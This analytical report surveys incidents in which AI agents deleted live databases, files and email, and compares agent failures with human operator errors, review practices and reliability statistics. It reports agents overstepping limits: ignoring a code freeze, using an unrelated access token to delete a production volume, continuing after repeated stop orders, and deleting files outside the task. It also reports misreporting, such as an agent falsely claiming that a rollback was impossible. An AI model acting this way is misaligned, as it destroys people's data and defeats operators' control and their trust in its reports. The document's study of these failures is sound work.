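Since July 2025, agents have deleted databases, files and email that people needed. Breaking a benchmark's online shop does less harm, because the tester can start a fresh copy. The accounts of the production cases show what the agents had permission to do and whether the backups worked. The evidence is uneven, because several accounts rest on one person's posts and the parties often disagree about who was to blame.

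### A test copy joined to the live files

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files. That post, which is no longer online, is the only evidence for the case. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer asked the agent to repair software that analyses old stock-options data. Its instructions were to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. In the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild the project's "mirror", a copy for testing.

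The mirror was only partly a copy. It contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to a folder somewhere else. Opening a junction shows the files at the other end, and deleting one of those files deletes the original. These junctions pointed to the live project. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* gives more detail on what happened next:

1. The agent found that the project's own script for building mirrors could not refresh an existing one.
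2. It wrote a cleanup script of its own to clear out the old mirror.
3. The cleanup script had a check to stop it deleting linked folders, but the check apparently covered only the junctions themselves and not the folders beneath them.
4. The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 of them belonged to the mirror, and the other 48,218 were live.
5. The live files included the data in which Git, the project's version-control program, stored earlier versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents.

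The third step is easy to get wrong. Suppose `mirror\prices` is a junction to `live\prices`, which has a subfolder named `2019`. A script can detect that `mirror\prices` is a junction and skip it, but `mirror\prices\2019` is an ordinary folder, and its properties don't show that its path runs through a junction. If the script deletes that folder, it deletes `live\prices\2019`.

The agent's script had a guard against linked folders, which would probably have passed a test that checked only whether the junctions survived. The ten successful jobs also provided no evidence about this danger, unless one of them had cleared a folder containing links.

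Only an instruction protected the live files. Read-only access would have blocked the deletions. A copy of the repository on another machine would have made recovery simple, but the developer admitted to not using GitHub properly for this. The agent reported the damage at once, but it deleted 540 files a second, too fast for anyone to stop it in time. TechRadar describes the files as unrecoverable, although some Reddit users suggested trying file-recovery software.

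### Databases within the agent's reach

Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025 because the test and live versions of an app shared it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building the app by giving the agent instructions in plain English. He did not know that the two versions shared a database. SaaStr says the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty, and wiped 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and had repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but the freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions.

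The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. He recovered the data, and The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described the rollback feature. Agents' admissions of failure were usually accurate in *AgentSWE*, and this one was also true, but the agent overstated the damage. A user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit disputed little of the account. Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He announced separate development and live databases. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, and the published app uses a separate one. Lemkin welcomed the change but said that users still had no way to enforce a true code freeze.

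Separate environments didn't protect PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in the company's staging system. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent's credentials did not match and that it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the delete command for the volume, which held the live database. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete anything.

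The volume's own backups disappeared with it, and Crane restored a copy that was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of. Railway also kept backups at another site, and Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says it recovered all the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in. Crane had already waited more than 30 hours by then, so the technical recovery was a small part of the outage.

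Crane blames Cursor for ignoring its own safety rules and Railway for its design. He says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway didn't make the choice clear when users created a token. Railway's website already delayed such deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the delay there too. Cooper attributed the deletion to a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything. The Daily WTF, a site about programming blunders, questioned why Crane's firm had kept the token in its code.

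Much of the publicity was about the agent's "confession" that it had guessed the volume belonged only to staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. A model writes such an explanation afterward, when asked, and it may not describe what led to the command. The deleted volume and Railway's description of the request are better evidence.

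Antipov (2026) reports a similar case in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. In July 2026, according to the report, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. If this report is accurate, a newer model made much the same mistake three months later.

### A test account that was too small

In February 2026, Summer Yue let OpenClaw, an open-source agent, sort her email. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on keeping AI systems to their users' intentions. According to the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Yue then asked it to review her real inbox and suggest what to delete, and told it to do nothing until she approved. It moved hundreds of messages to the trash or the archive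 without showing her a plan. This account rests on Yue's own posts.

Yue, whom Willison quotes, says her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness shortens the earlier part of the record because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. Her instruction to wait was in the shortened part, and she thinks it was lost.

A small test could not have revealed this. Suppose the model can take in 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each email uses 500. A test inbox of 100 emails needs 50,000 tokens, so the full record fits, including the instruction, and the test could have run for a year without the harness compacting (shortening) the record. An inbox of 5,000 emails needs 2.5 million tokens, so the harness has to compact the record many times.

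The cause is uncertain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes another user suggesting that standing instructions to "be proactive" caused it. Yue replied that she had deleted all she could find but might have missed something.

Under either explanation, the missing safeguard was a login that could read and label mail but not delete it. Yue also told the agent several times within three minutes to stop, but it kept going, and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says she had to intervene physically. She could probably recover most of the messages, because the agent had moved them to the trash or the archive.

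### Amazon's disputes with the Financial Times

The Financial Times has twice linked outages at Amazon to AI tools, and Amazon published a rebuttal each time. The first dispute concerns a December 2025 interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a newspaper's account based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Little is public about what the engineers had asked for or whether they had tried it elsewhere first. The newspaper also reported that Kiro had its operator's permissions and that nobody else had to approve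 the change, although a second approval would normally be required.

Amazon calls the event "user error" and says a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) caused it. The company says Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts by default, but this engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production. In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment, so both accounts could be true if Kiro made that choice and the permissions allowed it to go ahead.

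A senior AWS employee told the newspaper of at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable", as The Stack also reports. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. It had earlier denied only that the second incident affected a "customer facing AWS service".

The second dispute is about outages at Amazon's online store in early March 2026, when some customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports more than 22,000 complaints on an outage-tracking site. Amazon blamed a software deployment. An internal briefing note for a meeting then described a "trend of incidents" with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the note also mentioned new uses of generative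 AI that did not yet have established safeguards. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and Fortune (2026) reports that someone had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

In its rebuttal, Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer acted on inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let an engineer's mistake spread further than they should have. That identifies a missing safeguard, but the bad advice is still relevant. Amazon says it has fixed the problem and updated its guidance. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes one of the outages as a six-hour breakdown, but it isn't clear whether this was the incident involving the wiki.

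Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about what changed afterwards. The newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, mentions temporary two-person reviews of code changes on about 335 critical systems. If that is right, Amazon may have tightened review for all changes to those systems without a special rule for AI.

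### Cases from October and November 2026

In October 2026, the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, disappeared from a server weeks before its première. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources say the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server. Nobody has said publicly what job the agent had. The backup had failed, but the raw footage survived, so editors can rebuild the season for broadcast in 2027.

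The broadcaster, TV4, changed its account during the day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director later said that no agent had acted on its own and that the main problem was the backup. That afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff declined to comment. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* treats the role of AI as disputed, which seems right, because "the human factor" could include an employee giving an agent too much access.

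A smaller case from November is based on one person's post. William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, he returned to a message that Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. The task didn't require deleting any files. He recovered them from an existing backup on Dropbox.

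Much larger outages hit American air traffic control, Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase the same month, and some people suspected AI agents. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reports that companies and officials mostly blamed faulty updates and misconfigured systems, while outside experts called for an investigation. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which summarises findings by The Guardian, traces the cancellation of more than 18,000 flights to one faulty router and the other failures to separate software bugs. AI may have contributed indirectly, because models now find security flaws faster than companies can safely fix them. But hurried repairs by people are not failures of agents at operational work, so these outages shouldn't count as agent failures unless an investigation finds otherwise.

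### Model error or operator error

Most of these disputes are about whether the model or its operator made the mistake. One way to test each explanation is to imagine changing one thing at a time. A better decision by the agent might have avoided the loss under the same permissions, and ordinary safeguards might have prevented lasting damage even if the agent had sent the same command.

| Case | Better decision by the agent | Ordinary safeguard |
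|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, by obeying the freeze | Yes, separate databases |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Yes, if Kiro chose the deletion | Yes, narrower permissions or a second approval |
| Amazon's shop | Perhaps, by noticing that the wiki was old | Yes, a limit on how far one mistake can spread |
| Yue's email | Unclear, since the model may no longer have had the instruction | Yes, a login that cannot delete |
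| PocketOS | Yes, by asking before using the token | Yes, a narrower token or delayed deletion |
| Linked folders | Yes, by writing a correct script | Yes, read-only access to live files |
| Swedish TV show | Unknown | Yes, a working backup |
| Lecture notes | Yes, by leaving other files alone | Yes, and the backup worked |

In five of the eight cases, either change would probably have prevented the failure, so both explanations can be true. The lecture notes case comes closest to pure model error, because the request was simple and the owner had a backup. None is clearly pure operator error, though the Swedish case might be if TV4's account is correct.

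Some cases fit neither explanation alone. Yue gave a clear order, but if her account is correct, the harness dropped it before the model chose its next action. The model may have acted reasonably on the text it received. The bad advice the Amazon engineer received came from a wiki that someone had left out of date. In the Replit and PocketOS cases, "operator error" covers mistakes by both the customer and the supplier. Crane could have stored his token more carefully, but only Railway could add a delay to its API.

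Most of the parties also had a reason to prefer the explanation they gave. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blamed permissions. Railway, which sells hosting, blamed a customer's AI. Crane, who had angry customers of his own, blamed both of his suppliers. Replit's chief executive, by contrast, accepted that his company's product should have made the deletion impossible.

Safeguards that people had set up in advance are better evidence for the engineering view than the table's last column. Every entry in that column is a yes, but after any accident someone can name a safeguard that would have prevented it. Baude's Dropbox copy and Railway's offsite backups both saved the data. The code freeze, Cursor's safety rules and Yue's order to wait all failed, and all three were only text for the model to follow.

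The cases are weaker evidence about how capable the models are. Crane stresses that he was paying for a leading model with explicit safety rules, so buying a better model was not enough to protect him. But his case can't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 makes such mistakes less often than earlier models.

### Why a list of incidents gives no failure rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security products, including one for monitoring agents, so its count is better as a source of leads to check than as a measurement. Even a perfectly checked list of 188 cases would not show how often agents fail. The number of published cases is

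published cases = *N* × *p* × *r*

where *N* is the number of jobs that agents carried out, *p* is the chance that a job does damage, and *r* is the chance that someone publishes a damaging case. Only the left-hand side is known. The next table shows what 188 cases would imply under four invented combinations of *N* and *r*.

| Jobs carried out | Share of damaging cases published | Implied rate of damage |
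|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.1% | 1 in 53 |
| 10 million | 10% | 1 in 5,300 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 1 in 5,300 |
| 1 billion | 10% | 1 in 530,000 |

The highest rate is 10,000 times the lowest. An agent that did damage in one job out of 53 would be useless for most operational work, while one that did damage in one out of 530,000 might be acceptable for all but the most critical jobs. The trend in published cases is also hard to interpret. If agents did ten times as many jobs next year and each job was a fifth as likely to go wrong, the number of cases would still double.

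We can't infer a failure rate of one in eleven from the story of the linked folders, in which ten repairs worked and the eleventh failed. The developer posted because of the failure, and people rarely post about routine repairs that all work.

Some kinds of failure are also more likely to be published than others. A deleted database is sudden and obvious, and an agent's apology makes a good headline. Yue's email made news partly because of her job title. An agent that writes a backup script with a hidden fault gets no attention until someone needs the backup, and any coverage may then focus on the backup rather than the agent. Published cases therefore show little about latent faults, which may be the more common problem in operations. They also leave out damage that a team repaired within minutes and didn't mention. Large companies can keep their failures private; the Cost Explorer case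 became public because employees talked to a newspaper.

Public registers have the same gaps, though they lack a security vendor's incentive to find many cases. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists five reports on the Replit deletion, and its *Railway API* page lists three on PocketOS. Those counts reflect how much coverage each incident received, not how severe it was. The OECD's entry on Yue's email has an AI-generated summary and a warning not to treat it as the organisation's official view. These registers are useful for learning what can go wrong, since one well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen.

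A failure rate would have to come from companies that record successes as well as failures. Amazon said it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but a reader can't check that without knowing how many changes were made with and without agents, and how many of each did damage. Some companies may not be able to count what their agents do. Railway's interface handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from any automated script, so a host like Railway would first need a way to identify requests from agents.

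## How people compare as operators and as reviewers

Whether an agent that fails at one job in a hundred would be a good replacement for an engineer depends on how often the engineer fails. Few studies compare agents and people on the same work. One is DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of database problems. People's reliability also matters because many firms that use agents rely on a person to approve the agent's changes or take over when it gets stuck, and a good operator isn't necessarily good at catching another operator's mistakes.

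### How often operators make mistakes

*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports on surveys by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres. The institute asked 220 people about outages in the past three years that were at least "significant", a category that starts with limited disruptions that cost little or nothing. 92% said human error had contributed to these outages, and they were split almost equally between calling its part minor, moderate and major. When asked how people had contributed, 59% of respondents named staff who failed to follow procedures.

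These are shares of outages, so they don't show how often people make mistakes. People build, maintain and change nearly everything in a data centre, so investigators who look for human error will find some behind most failures. The 59% would be more informative if we knew how often staff skip a procedure without an outage following.

Human reliability analysis, which engineers developed largely for nuclear plants, tries to estimate the chance that a person will make an error on a given task. The table gives four basic estimates from HEART, a British method from the 1980s.

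| Task | Chance of error |
|---|---|
| Change a system's state in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 26% |
| Complex task that needs a high level of understanding and skill | 16% |
| Change a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.3% |
| Familiar, well-designed routine task, done by a trained and motivated person with time to correct errors | 0.04% |

The estimates assume that nothing else makes the task harder. An analyst multiplies them by up to 11 if the operator has too little time to notice and correct an error, and by up to 17 if the situation is unfamiliar. Under severe time pressure, the 0.3% in the third row becomes 3.3%. The estimates are rough (the plausible range for the first row is 14% to 42%), and they don't come from database administration.

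Even so, a 0.3% error rate means a 99.7% success rate, which is below the minimum Rabanser and colleagues want from agents in high-stakes work, so services run by people need safeguards too. By these estimates, procedures and checking cut the error rate for the same kind of job by a factor of nearly 90.

### GitLab's deleted database

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss their code. On 31 January 2017, one of its engineers deleted the live database while trying to repair a copy of it. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains how this happened.

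The site depended on one primary database server. A secondary server copied every change and could take over if the primary failed. That evening the load on the database rose, partly because of spam and partly because a background job was deleting an employee's account, which staff had mistakenly scheduled for removal after a troll reported it for abuse. The secondary fell behind. By about 23:00 the primary had discarded records that the secondary still needed, so copying stopped. To restart it, an engineer had to empty the secondary's data directory and copy everything again.

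The engineer emptied the directory, but the copying program hung with no explanation. After several attempts it reported that the primary had too few connections available for copying. The engineers raised that limit, and then the database failed to restart because a different connection limit was far too high. That limit had been wrong for almost a year without causing trouble. They lowered it and the database restarted, but the copying program still produced no output, which is normal until the primary begins to send data. A colleague knew this but wasn't there, and neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's manual made it clear.

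At about 23:30 an engineer guessed that leftover files were the problem and emptied the directory again, this time on the primary by mistake. The servers' names began with db1 and db2. The engineer noticed and stopped the command after a second or two, but only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes remained, according to GitLab's first notice (2017). The team then looked for another copy of the data.

| Copy of the data | Condition that night |
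|---|---|
| Secondary server | Already emptied for the repair |
| Daily backup in cloud storage | No files there |
| Disk snapshots by the hosting company | Never switched on for the database servers |
| Daily snapshot for the test system | Almost 24 hours old |
| Extra snapshot for the test system | About six hours old |

The daily backup had failed silently, like the script in the earlier example. The backup program was made for an older version of the database and stopped with an error. The system emailed a warning, but the receiving mail server rejected it because it lacked the required authentication. No one was responsible for testing the backups, so they weren't tested regularly.

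GitLab had a six-hour-old snapshot only because an engineer had wanted fresh data for an unrelated trial. Copying it back from the test system's slow disks took about 18 hours. GitLab estimates it lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, but the code was stored elsewhere and survived. InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) also lists tiredness as a cause, which GitLab's own analysis doesn't mention.

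GitLab began taking hourly snapshots. It also started work on automatic restore tests and on command prompts that show more clearly which server an engineer is using. It put less emphasis on blocking dangerous commands, because a block protects against only one of the many ways to lose data.

### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million in August 2012 after a technician failed to install new software on one of eight servers. The SEC, the American securities regulator, describes the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The new software reused a switch that had once activated an old function, which was still on the eighth server. The function stayed inactive until 1 August, when customers' orders began to use the switch. It no longer detected when an order was complete, so the server kept sending more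 orders. In 45 minutes, 212 orders resulted in over 4 million trades.

An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Then, while looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too.

Agents have failed in similar ways.

| Failure | People | Agents |
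|---|---|---|
| Acting on the wrong system | GitLab's engineer emptied the primary instead of the secondary | PocketOS's agent deleted live data during work on the staging system |
| Making things worse during a repair | Knight's staff spread the fault to seven more servers | Agents in Incident-Arena set a connection limit correctly, then raised it too high |
| Having no recent backup to hand | GitLab's daily backups had failed | PocketOS's recent backups disappeared with the live data |

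These cases can't show whether people or agents fail more often, but they weaken any argument that depends on agents making mistakes no engineer would make. The GitLab team also showed the human adaptation Cook describes when it rebuilt the site from a snapshot that nobody had intended as a backup.

### Where agents differ from people

Agents work faster than people, but a destructive command runs equally fast whoever sends it. GitLab's engineer reacted within two seconds of starting to empty the wrong directory and saved less than 2% of the data. Agents and people differ more in the time they take between commands. About half an hour passed between emptying the right directory and emptying the wrong one, so a colleague had a chance to step in. An agent might get through the same steps in a few minutes with nobody watching.

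Copies of one model may also all make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 companies each do the same job once a month, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each time. The average is one disaster a month, whoever does the job. If people do it and their errors are independent, the chance of ten or more disasters in a given month is about one in ten million. If copies of a single model do it and all fail under the same conditions, one month in 1,000 has 1,000 disasters on average, and the other months have none. Real cases fall between these two extremes, because people share some misconceptions and copies of a model work on different systems. But a developer who corrects the model can correct every copy.

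An engineer who has wiped the wrong server will probably remember it for years, while an agent will remember it only if the harness keeps a record. Companies sometimes learn too narrowly from their mistakes. Ten months before its big loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data after a drill. According to the SEC, the firm fixed that problem but didn't consider more broadly whether its controls could stop wrong orders.

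People can stop and ask for help, though under pressure they may not. In GitLab's account, the first request for help comes after the deletion. In the experiment described earlier, agents often went ahead when requests were vague, but a fair comparison would give engineers the same requests.

Accountability is harder to transfer to an agent. An engineer may lose a job or a reputation over a mistake, and an agent has neither. However, the SEC's order was against Knight rather than the technician, and GitLab said it would leave engineers' names out of its working notes. No one at GitLab had been responsible for testing the backups. An agent could run those tests every night, but a person would still have to make sure it did.

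### Why supervising automation is hard

Having a person supervise the agent can fail, even though it seems to combine the strengths of both. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, using the example of industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

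Better automation makes it harder for people to monitor a system and to take over from it. Operators lose skills that they rarely use, and someone who has only been watching may not understand the current state of the plant well enough to take control quickly. People also struggle to pay attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. If the machine decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the operator can't check each decision as it is made. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automatic systems may need the most operator training, because people so rarely have to intervene.

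Suppose an engineer handles 100 incidents a year, 90 of them routine. If an agent takes over the routine ones, the engineer is left with the ten hardest and a tenth of the practice. If a better agent also resolves eight of those ten, the engineer handles only the two hardest incidents each year. A more capable agent therefore needs less human help, but that help is less dependable because the engineer has had less practice.

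Bainbridge recommends regular manual work or practice on simulators. A software team could have its engineers repair deliberately broken copies of its system, much as agents do in SREGym. But as Bainbridge points out, people can't simulate faults they haven't thought of.

### How closely people review AI work

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer in June 2025 set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

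| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment in a human review | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. If the share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so each reviewer faced perhaps three and a half times as many lines.

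Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written work, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. If the company had begun merging many changes that failed immediately, both measures should have risen.

Revert rates would not show faults that nobody had noticed yet, such as a backup script that fails silently. The number of AI-written pull requests rose fastest after November 2025, so many had been live for less than six months when the study ended. Engineers may also repair a bad change with another change rather than revert it. The researchers had no data on outages or defects, and say they can't rule out a loss of quality. Even if the share of changes that cause an outage stayed at 1%, three times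 as many changes would use up a service's error budget three times as fast.

Other studies disagree about how carefully people review AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Among the most heavily automated contributors, the review rate fell from about 50% before agents were in use to below 30%. Because it was already low before then, AI can't fully explain the low rate.

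*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), by contrast, found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments than human ones. Pull requests from all five agents were merged faster on average than human ones, possibly because people gave agents simpler tasks.

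These studies count reviews and comments, not the errors that reviewers catch. METR's study of software maintainers comes closer to measuring errors caught, because the maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests. However, they were taking part in a study and didn't have a day's worth of other pull requests waiting.

### AI use and unstable software

Surveys by DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, are less reassuring than the flat revert rate. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) links greater use of AI to faster delivery and more instability, meaning releases that fail or need unplanned repairs. RedMonk (2025) quotes DORA's estimate that if two people have the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report faster delivery and more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised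 that speed improved first, because there is always pressure to move faster.

This is a correlation in self-reported data, so it doesn't prove that AI caused the instability. Teams that adopt AI eagerly may also take more risks with releases. The findings from DORA and from He and colleagues could both be right, because a release can fail in production without anyone reverting it, and one well-equipped company may do better than most.

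According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI says that developers need extra time to check AI-written code and that testing and approval become bottlenecks. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a personal blog post, says that in the report's model the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%. A team that also made twice as many changes would have 2.4 times as many failures. The post also reports a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. These figures need more caution, because both could be true of the same teams only if they were making about half as many pull requests as before.

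Data from CircleCI, which sells automated testing, point to more work for reviewers and engineers. Only 70.8% of automated runs on the main version of CircleCI customers' code succeeded, the lowest rate in five years, according to Thoughtworks, a consultancy. Someone has to deal with each failed run, even though it is not an outage and may mean that a test stopped a bad change.

### When a review prevents failures

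In a 2026 survey by PagerDuty, which sells alerting software, 44% of organisations required a person to be involved when AI fixed problems that affected customers, according to Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute, dar poate crea probleme*. How much protection this gives depends on whether that person has the evidence, time and authority to stop a bad change.

A second technician at Knight Capital could have compared the software on the eight servers, and the SEC concluded that such a check could have prevented the loss. It would probably have worked, since it was quick and had a clear answer that didn't depend on the first technician's word. Knight's annual review of its risk controls, by contrast, was useless. Five months before the failure, the chief executive signed a certificate about the controls without noticing that it did not say they complied with the rules.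 Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements in a report that contained a similar mistake.

Approving an agent's work can also become a formality. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful one will come up about once a week. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 99.9% of the time and would have little reason to start reading. If the agent asked only about actions that can't be undone, and there were two of those a day, the reviewer could spend 15 minutes on each. The reviewer should also check the system itself, not just the agent's summary. Requiring a more senior reviewer, which Amazon denies having done for AI-assisted changes, would not help if that person had just as little time.

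Automated safeguards can take over some of the checking. Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback after its monthly merged changes more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

A team can test its reviews by adding known faulty changes to the queue and blocking them from reaching the live system. The faults should be rare enough that reviewers don't expect them. If reviewers stop nine in ten, review cuts failures of that kind by 90%, but if they stop only one in ten, the firm will have almost as many failures as before.

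## How much evidence would show that an agent is reliable enough

A firm can stop reviewing every change an agent makes once it has enough evidence that the agent rarely fails. How much evidence it needs depends mainly on how rare the failures have to be.

Suppose an agent has done a job *n* times without a failure. If every run has the same chance *p* of failing and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would make the record less than 5% likely. The highest value left, called the 95% upper bound, satisfies

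(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

An agent therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which takes a nightly job more than eight years. The backup script in the earlier example logged about 190 successes. Even if all of them had been true, the failure rate could still have been 1.6%, or about six failures a year. The developer whose agent deleted 48,218 files had seen ten repairs go well. The exact formula, which is better than the approximation for so few runs, gives an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate.

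If a job runs at a steady pace, a team that wants to show it fails less than once in a given period needs to watch it run without failure for three times that long. To show that a nightly job fails less than once in ten years, the team would have to watch it for 30 years without seeing a failure.

### What one failure does to the bound

A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. In general, if a trial permits *k* failures, the bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of *k* or fewer failures is 5%:

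Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) of [*n*! / (*i*! (*n* − *i*)!)] × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*i*) = 0.05

The table shows trials designed to demonstrate a rate below 1 in 1,000. The last two columns give the chance that an agent better than the requirement passes.

| Failures permitted | Runs needed | Years of a nightly job | Pass chance if true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Pass chance if true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
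|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 8 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 13 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 17 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 29 | 57% | 99.9% |

A trial that permits no failures is the shortest, but it rejects most agents that are twice as good as they need to be. The team has to choose the number of permitted failures beforehand, because extending the trial after each failure gives a bad agent several chances to pass.

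Fixing the cause of a failure doesn't restore the clean record, because the fix may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that running the repaired system for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

### The limits of testing

Aircraft and nuclear engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a single copy fail, or 114 years to see one failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

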